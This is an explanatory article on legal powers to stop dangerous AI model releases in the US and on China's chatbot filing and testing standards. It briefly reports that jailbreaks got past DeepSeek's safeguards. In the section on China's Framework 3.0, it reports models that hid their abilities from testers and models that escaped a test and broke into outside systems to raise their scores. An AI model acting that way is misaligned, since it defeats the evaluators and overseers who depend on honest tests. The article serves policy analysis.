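In a hypothetical case, an American company has finished a model and plans to release it in three weeks. In a laboratory trial with the safety filters off, 30 of 100 beginners using the model grow a harmless relative of a dangerous virus, compared with 10 of 100 who have only the internet. The company says its filters will block questions about growing viruses and that it will release the model as planned.

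| Proposal | Who could stop the release | What they would have to show | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current law | Commerce secretary, by an export letter | That access may involve weapons of mass destruction; no public proof | About a day, judging by June |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk; a preliminary judgement is enough at first | The same day, if the danger cannot wait |
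| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | That the system could cause catastrophic harm | By emergency order |
| Senate draft (September) | The government, subject to a court challenge | That the model is unsafe; details under negotiation | Undecided |
| Anthropic's draft (October) | A court, at the government's request | Imminent catastrophic risk | Hours to weeks, depending on the judge |

The FRONTIER Act has the clearest timetable. If the company's evaluator concluded that the risk was imminent, the evaluator would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then issue a provisional order, normally after giving the company a chance to respond and fix the problem. If there were no time for that, the secretary could issue the order first and explain why in writing.

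The company would have ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have to hold it and decide within another 30 days. The provisional order would last at most 45 days. To continue the ban, the secretary would have to give written reasons and issue a final order lasting 90 days, which the secretary could renew on fresh findings. The company could ask a federal court in Washington to review the evidence only after the final order, and the judge could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. The company could therefore lose a product for six weeks before any judge looked at the trial, although it could bring a constitutional challenge sooner.

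Disobeying the order would cost up to 10 million dollars a day. A company with annual revenue of 50 billion dollars takes in about 137 million a day, so some executives might be willing to pay. But anyone who wilfully broke the order could also go to prison for up to ten years, which would probably make executives take it more seriously.

The company could reasonably argue that the trial measured a model without filters, whereas the law should judge the product as sold. That defence depends on the filters working, and testers have so far broken through most of them. The company could also reasonably argue that the information is public, because the bill excludes answers that are accessible elsewhere "in a substantially similar form". The trial helps the government rebut this, since beginners with the whole internet did much worse than those with the model. But if every individual answer appears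 in some textbook, a judge might still side with the company. The bill would be clearer if its test were how much the model helps people, regardless of where each fact can be found.

Finally, the company could say that an unreleased model endangers nobody yet. The outcome would then depend heavily on the meaning of "imminent", because a slower procedure would apply if the evaluator agreed that the danger was real but not imminent. The government would receive the evaluator's report at once, but the company would have 14 days to say what it planned to do, and the evaluator would have another seven to say whether that was enough. The evaluator's opinion would arrive on the day of the release. The bill sets no fine for rejecting the evaluator's advice, though the department's rules could make some corrections compulsory.

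### How soon is "imminent"?

Safety advocates called Anthropic's draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Both use the same standard, so the difference is partly procedural. Under the FRONTIER Act, an official can stop a model and defend the decision afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, the government must first persuade a judge, and the company may release the model in the meantime. If the company publishes the weights, the government cannot recall them even if it later wins the case.

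The standard of imminent danger is also a problem. In everyday language, a danger is imminent when it is about to happen, but a terrorist might need many months to grow and spread a virus. No attack would be imminent on the day a model was released, even if the release made one much more likely. The model would become easy to ban only when somebody was close to using it, and by about then a ban would no longer help.

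American courts have read "imminent" more broadly. In a 1996 case on a hazardous waste law, the Supreme Court held that the threat must exist now, though the harm may come later. The FRONTIER Act allows a similar reading. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is itself a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. On that reading, the government would have to show that the chance exists today, and a release planned in three weeks should qualify. A court could still read the definition more narrowly, but Congress could easily clarify it.

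Experience with medicines suggests that officials rarely use a power worded like this. Since 1962 the US health secretary has been able to suspend a drug immediately if it is an "imminent hazard", but has apparently done so only once, in 1977, to stop sales of the diabetes drug phenformin. Drug regulators can manage with such a demanding standard because companies need their approval before selling a drug. None of these proposals requires approval before a model is released, so officials would have to use the emergency power against dangers that ordinary licensing catches in medicine.

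Anthropic has a reasonable argument for involving a judge. It had just lost two products for up to 18 days because of an unpublished order it considered mistaken, and its relations with the administration were already hostile. An official who can stop any model on a preliminary judgement could also use that power to punish a company or help its competitor. Anthropic's public concession was about a different part of the draft, the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

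Mine safety law already has a better definition. An inspector may order miners out if a condition could reasonably be expected to kill or seriously injure someone "before such condition or practice can be abated". This test compares how soon the harm could happen with how long it would take to remove the danger. A company can switch off a model on its own computers in minutes, so the government would need evidence of a fairly immediate threat. Nobody can recall open weights once they are published, so the power would apply before publication. Judges could still review the order within days, which would protect companies better than the FRONTIER Act's wait of up to 45 days.

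### What would happen to state law

Developers and many Republicans want one national rule. Scott Peters, a Democrat who supports the FRONTIER Act, also prefers uniform standards to a "fifty-state patchwork", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. The argument for uniform standards is reasonable for frontier models, since a company trains one model for the whole country and cannot sensibly build a separate one for each state. But a federal override, called *preemption*, also removes state protections, and the federal replacement might be weaker.

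Obernolte and Trahan began with a broader draft in early June, the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed but judged that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. The July bill limits preemption to three functions, which *Congress moves at tech pace* counts as one sign of serious revision.

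Those functions are disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. States could not adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in these areas. Most of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act falls within them, though lawyers would argue about whether "new" exempts existing duties. States could still enforce general laws, so California's nuisance case against OpenAI could continue. The sponsors may not have intended it, but states might also be able to forbid the release of dangerous models, as California's vetoed bill would have done, because a ban is not disclosure, an audit or an incident report.

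State attorneys general could choose to receive incident reports and sue developers that break the federal rules. This is a good compromise because a state could act when a president's officials were reluctant to.

The July text gives developers at least a year to publish a federal framework but does not delay preemption, which would presumably begin at once. If preemption also overrode existing state duties, developers could spend a year without any legal obligation to have a framework. Congress could prevent this by keeping the state laws in force until the federal duties begin.

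ARI is stricter and wants Congress to leave all state laws on frontier AI in place unless the federal law has compulsory standards, real tests and a clear procedure for stopping a release. Even then, the federal law would preempt state laws only on the specific tasks that the federal government takes over, and compliance would not protect a company from lawsuits. Requiring federal standards before preemption seems better, since states have already shown that they will legislate and Congress has not.

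### The accord of 29 September

While Congress negotiated, the president chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page text with a second page for signatures. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it says that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

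- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, including biological, chemical and cyber risks and any unintended hacking;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

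This structure is sound, and banks use a similar one. In the invented case, the internal controls should detect the model's effect on beginners, and the outside evaluator should confirm it. The board committee could then insist on stronger filters or a delay. It would probably do so if the directors understood the evidence, but they would also know how much revenue the release would bring, and nobody outside the company could overrule them.

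The accord creates no legal duty, as Mascellino points out, and Trump called it "morally binding". A company that publicly promised outside audits and then skipped them might face a lawsuit for misleading customers, the kind of claim California has made against OpenAI. But the accord is a poor basis for such a claim because it is written in terms of what companies "should" do.

The signatories already disagreed about what the accord had achieved. Amodei called it "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord mentions that laws or regulations might eventually make sense. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which Congress could copy.

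### The administration's case against regulation

Trump wants AI companies to regulate themselves and has promised not to "stifle" a technology that he expects to outdo the Industrial Revolution. In its June order on testing, his administration credited rapid growth to "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" that Biden had imposed. It fears that China will overtake the United States if American companies have to wait for permission. RANE, which analyses political risks for businesses, likewise warned in June that the administration's own restrictions could help Chinese competitors sell their models abroad.

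A 45-day suspension is short, but a company that releases four models a year and lost 45 days on each would have its newest model off the market for almost half the year. A power to block models could also discourage testing, since a company that looks hard for dangerous abilities may give officials a reason to block its model. Compulsory outside tests would reduce the incentive to avoid testing but add to the delay.

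Critics reply that self-policing has already failed. ARI says that in the past two years each of the three leading developers has retreated from its safety commitments or worked around them, and that no outside standard prevented it. Anthropic's and OpenAI's revisions to their frameworks partly support that charge. Both companies' decisions to hold back models this autumn are evidence against it, but they acted under heavy public pressure.

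The administration's record also weakens its case. In June it stopped two models and delayed others while opposing regulation in principle. Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that such unpredictability confuses markets and deters investors, and that clamping down just before a release does not slow the development of more capable models. A company cannot prepare for a private letter the way it can for a written rule, even a strict one. If officials are going to stop models in an emergency anyway, a law with a standard, a deadline and a right of appeal would probably be easier on companies than the present arrangement.

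Congress has moved more easily on bills that do not involve stopping anyone. The House Science Committee approved the AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, by a vote of 29 to 0. The committee says the bill promotes secure technology and better coordination between government and industry.

### Licences for chips

Since October 2022, the United States has required exporters to get a licence before selling the most powerful AI-training chips to China. Officials decide which chips count by using a score based mainly on how many trillion operations a chip performs per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. A score of 4,800 or more generally triggers the strictest controls. Nvidia's A100 chip performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit values, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992. Nvidia later designed the H20 for Chinese customers, with a score of 2,368. In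 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too, and that August the government agreed to grant licences in return for 15 per cent of the revenue.

Chips are much easier to license than models. Officials can count them and find out what they can do without running a trial with beginners, and a few companies make nearly all the advanced ones. But a chip's score measures computing power, not danger, and the licence depends mostly on who the customer is.

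For years the controls also had a large gap, because Chinese developers could rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad and use them over the internet. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close it. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, advanced chips now require a licence if they are for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The owner of a data centre in Malaysia, for example, must therefore consider who its customers are as well as where it is located.

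Large training runs should be fairly easy to notice. An Nvidia H100, a common chip for training, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers typically get perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. A run of 10²⁶ operations would then take

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds,

or about 290 days on 10,000 chips. Few tenants rent that many chips for that long. A Chinese company could still hide behind intermediaries or divide the work among several data centres, though dividing it makes training slower and harder. Small jobs, such as removing the safeguards from an open-weight model, would not stand out at all.

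The evidence suggests that the controls slow Chinese developers without stopping them. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, published in November by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to foreign data centres entirely. If that is correct, remote access had been undermining the earlier controls, and the new rule could have a large effect.

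Export controls don't account for the whole gap, since American companies also spend far more on data centres. Chips also still reach China despite the controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*. The controls also give China a strong reason to replace Nvidia. DeepSeek said in December that Huawei chips already handled substantial traffic for one of its models. Running a model for customers is easier than training a new one, so this does not yet show that China can do without American chips.

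Requiring licences for chip exports would not stop the model in the invented case, because an American company can buy its chips at home. But it could delay a Chinese developer's release of the weights of an equally capable model. Congress was considering tighter chip controls in early December as part of the annual defence bill.

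## China's filing rules and national standards

Since August 2023, China has required companies to test a chatbot's model before release, send the results to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and wait for the regulator to accept them. American law does not require a company to get permission before it releases a chatbot. The official Chinese tests mostly check for forbidden content, much of it political, and do not require any questions about weapons.

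### How a service gets approved

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which in practice includes nearly any public chatbot.

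To launch a generative AI service, a start-up in Hangzhou would first write a bank of test questions, put them to the model and check samples of the training data. It would then send a report to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which passes the application on to Beijing. Officials may also test the model themselves. If they are satisfied, the service gets a filing number and a place on a public list, which had 302 entries by the end of 2024.

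The interim measures do not expressly let the CAC refuse a filing. In Chinese law, a filing is supposed to be a notification rather than a request for permission. But a company that launches without filing violates Article 17, and under Article 21 officials can order it to suspend the service if it refuses to correct the violation or the case is serious. The CAC can therefore block a launch by not accepting the paperwork. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the *Financial Times* in 2024 that the company's model had failed the first time for unclear reasons. Staff had to ask other companies what to change, and the process took months.

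Officials keep some control after a service launches. Companies must explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors on request, and they must report users who break the law. If a foreign service does not comply, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can have it blocked.

### What the tests contain

The interim measures do not explain how to test a model. Seven months after their publication, TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, issued a technical document that does, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260, 2024). A revised version became a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as voluntary, but the standard is meant to support the filing system, so a company that ignored it would probably have trouble getting approval.

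The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the full text of the standard, sets these minimum sizes and pass marks:

| Test | Material | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | At least 1,000 questions, drawn at random from a bank of 2,000 or more | At least 90 per cent of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 300, from a bank of 500 or more | At least 95 per cent refused |
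| Questions the model should answer | At least 300, from a bank of 500 or more | No more than 5 per cent refused |
| Training data, checked by people | At least 4,000 items of each kind, such as text or images | At least 96 per cent acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | At least 10 per cent of the data | At least 98 per cent acceptable |

Companies must update the question banks every month. They also need a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, which they update every week.

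An answer is unacceptable if it contains any of 31 types of risk. Eight are classed as violating "socialist core values". Three of these are plainly political: inciting subversion of the state, harming national security or the country's image, and promoting separatism. The other five include terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography and false information. Of the remaining 23 types, nine concern discrimination and 14 cover commercial violations such as copyright infringement, harm to people's rights, and wrong or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

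No risk type mentions weapons. Companies need at least 50 questions on each of the first 17 types and 20 on each of the others, which accounts for 1,130 of the 2,000 questions required. At least 150 of those 1,130 must be on the three political types. The company chooses the subjects of the remaining 870, so it could, but doesn't have to, include some on nerve agents or viruses, perhaps as examples of terrorism. The questions that a model should answer must also cover China's political system, history and national heroes, so developers can't pass by making the model refuse all political questions.

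The 2024 document had one sentence on mass harm. It told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to pay attention to AI's possible use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. The document included no test to go with this advice, and the 2025 standard omits the sentence.

Adding a few weapons questions would not be enough, because the pass mark is an average. Suppose a company puts ten questions about making weapons into its bank of 2,000. A random draw of 1,000 would include about five. A model that answered all five in full could still score 99.5 per cent, far above the required 90. An average is reasonable for biased or insulting answers, whose harm grows with their number, but an attacker may need only one useful answer about a virus. A weapons test would need its own pass mark, close to 100 per cent, and some way to measure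 how much the answers help a beginner.

Two features of the standard are worth copying. Its limit on refusals discourages developers from making a model so cautious that it is useless. NIST's test for DNA suppliers has no comparably strict limit on false alarms. The standard also applies the harmful-content test to the model's direct output, before any filter changes it, which is the right thing to test if the developer also plans to publish the weights.

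### Frameworks that discuss weapons

The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre published in September 2025 under the CAC's guidance, covers nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It says that a model's training data may include basic knowledge of these weapons, and that some systems can also search outside documents while answering. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, an article in the state-run *China Daily* (Jiang, 2025), quotes a passage saying that extremists or terrorists could use these abilities to design, make and use such weapons.

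The main remedy is to keep sensitive material on these weapons, and on missiles, out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues' experiment suggests that this can work, but a search tool could still supply the missing information. The remedy therefore addresses only one of the two routes the drafters describe.

The drafters also consider loss of control possible, with AI suddenly becoming far more capable, obtaining resources by itself, copying itself and competing with people for power. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the framework calls for people to keep the final decision at critical stages. The framework also proposes "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations, much like the switch in the American AI Kill Switch Act. It grades risk on five levels, from low to extremely serious, according to how intelligent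 a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it (SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*).

Framework 2.0 is not binding, but Chinese officials can turn such guidance into standards quickly. Within four months of the first framework's release in 2024, TC260 had drafted a list of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of those were in force by October 2025. Ten days after publishing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. The finished standards that Sheehan and Singer mention cover labelling of AI-generated content, so TC260 seems to have moved faster on labelling than on weapons.

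Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), research institutes and companies worked on it with TC260, again under the CAC's guidance. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) gives more attention to agents and AI-run cyberattacks. It describes models that hid their abilities from testers, and others that escaped from a test and broke into real outside systems to improve their scores. The second case closely matches the break-in at Hugging Face two months earlier, although the framework names no company. It also acknowledges that users can remove an open-source model's safeguards and that the developer cannot repair every copy.

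The drafters want governments to work out common rules for catastrophic AI risks, but they call promoting innovation the "first priority". Version 3.0 is not mandatory either. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law calls it a benchmark that regulators may follow.

### The amended Cybersecurity Law

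China's parliament added the first article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in amendments that took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the new Article 20, the state supports AI research, training data and computing power, and "strengthens risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision" (translation by the law firm Haynes Boone). The article sets no danger threshold and requires no particular test, but it gives future rules on frontier risks a firmer legal basis than a committee's framework could.

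The amendments also raised fines. An operator of critical infrastructure that neglects its security duties can now be fined up to 10 million yuan (about 1.4 million dollars), ten times the old maximum, if the consequences are especially grave, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). The limit for other network operators is 2 million yuan. A large AI company could easily afford either fine, and would probably worry more about having its service suspended. The law now covers anyone abroad who endangers China's cybersecurity, and the authorities can freeze their assets if the consequences are grave. This might apply to a foreign developer whose AI agents broke into a Chinese network.

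China had no single national AI law when Caixin Global (2025) reported on the amendments. New AI legislation is on the State Council's agenda for 2026, according to compliancehub.wiki, a website for compliance staff. This may not lead to a law, since an AI law was also on the council's plans for 2023 and 2024.

### Tests of Chinese models

Several leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so their safeguards matter outside China too. CAISI's 2025 report found that a jailbreak easily got past DeepSeek's safeguards, and that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government claims four times as often as American models did. Both results are consistent with a filing system that checks political answers closely and barely considers weapons. But CAISI belongs to a rival government, and its jailbreak result covers malicious requests in general, with no separate figure for biology.

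The best-known claim about biology comes from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, a DeepSeek competitor. He said in February 2025 that DeepSeek's model had done worse than almost any other in Anthropic's test of whether models give out hard-to-find information about biological weapons. He said the model had no safeguards against doing so, but he did not think it was dangerous yet. Anthropic did not publish the test, and Amodei was campaigning for tighter controls on chip exports to China. DeepSeek has since replaced the models in both tests.

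These results are evidence of weak safeguards, but they do not measure uplift. A model that answers every question may help a novice less than a more capable model that refuses half of them. To measure uplift, someone would have to give Chinese models to novices in a laboratory, as researchers did with American models in 2025.

Chinese developers have published much less about such dangers than their American competitors. METR counted twelve companies with a safety framework, none of them Chinese. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a voluntary pledge to test their models for safety, though this is much less specific than setting a threshold. DeepSeek acknowledged in a 2025 article in *Nature* that a jailbreak could make its R1 model produce plans for explosives, and that the model's better reasoning could make those plans more workable. It also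 warned that users could retrain the public version to remove its protections.

The most detailed Chinese work comes from the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. In July 2025 it published a framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. Crossing a "yellow line" calls for stronger safeguards, and crossing a "red line" means suspending development or release. The laboratory tested recent Chinese and foreign models and found none beyond a red line, but it could not rule out that most of them had crossed the yellow line in biology and chemistry. Anthropic had been similarly unsure about Claude Opus 4 two months earlier and responded by switching on stronger safeguards, which the Shanghai framework does not oblige any company to do.

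### How well the system works

China's main advantage is speed. TC260 has published three frameworks in three years, and it had a usable test for chatbots seven months after the government issued the interim measures. The European standards organisations have spent more than three years on the EU's high-risk rules. The Chinese documents also gain force in stages, which makes mistakes fairly easy to correct along the way. A committee describes a danger and turns part of the description into a voluntary standard, which the regulator then uses to decide who may launch a service.

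For mass harm, though, the process has stopped at the first stage. The frameworks discuss weapons but are not binding, and the interim measures and testing standard, which do have real effects, do not mention weapons. TC260 could change this without a new law by adding weapons to the 31 types of risk, with a separate pass mark. The CAC can already hold back a model that fails.

Chinese specialists generally praise the frameworks. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai laboratory called version 2.0 a "major leap" because its aim had grown from preventing particular risks to keeping AI under human control. Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology considers the attention to extreme risks one of its most important changes. Neither is entirely independent, since Wang is listed as a drafter of the 2025 testing standard and Hong as a drafter of the 2024 document.

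Others in China are less satisfied. In *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (翁, 2025), Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, objects that existing research treats AI like an ordinary social risk. He wants safety thresholds and worst-case planning to prevent an AI equivalent of the Chernobyl accident. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), from the state research institute CAICT, concludes that AI safety is getting harder to test and that traditional management methods fit it poorly. *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (鲁, 肖 and colleagues, 2026) is a Tsinghua University collection on misuse by terrorists that grew partly out of talks with the Brookings Institution in Munich. One chapter is about whether China and the United States could contain the danger together.

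Foreign analysts reach similar conclusions about testing but are more doubtful about the government's priorities. Sheehan and Singer think China's system for evaluating frontier risks lags behind the American one and that the government still gives development more weight than risk. They expect binding rules to remain mainly about political content. The American research centre that translated the 2025 standard doubts that officials can enforce the standard's stricter parts, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

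Outsiders cannot easily settle that question. The CAC publishes the names of approved services but not the assessment reports, the failures or the reasons for them. Companies also write their own test questions, and DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu helped draft the standard. The developers' involvement probably makes the standard more practical. But if the CAC approved a weak test as a favour, or rejected a sound one for political reasons, the public would probably not find out.

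The filing system also leaves out anything a company does not offer to the Chinese public. Article 2 exempts research, development and internal use, so a developer could train a dangerous model and run it on its own computers without filing. It is unclear whether publishing weights on a foreign website counts as offering a service in China. Military use is also outside the rules, although the interim measures never mention it. In October 2025 Reuters reported finding Chinese military tenders that referred to DeepSeek's models. If the army built one of these models into a drone swarm or a command system, it would not have to file with the CAC.
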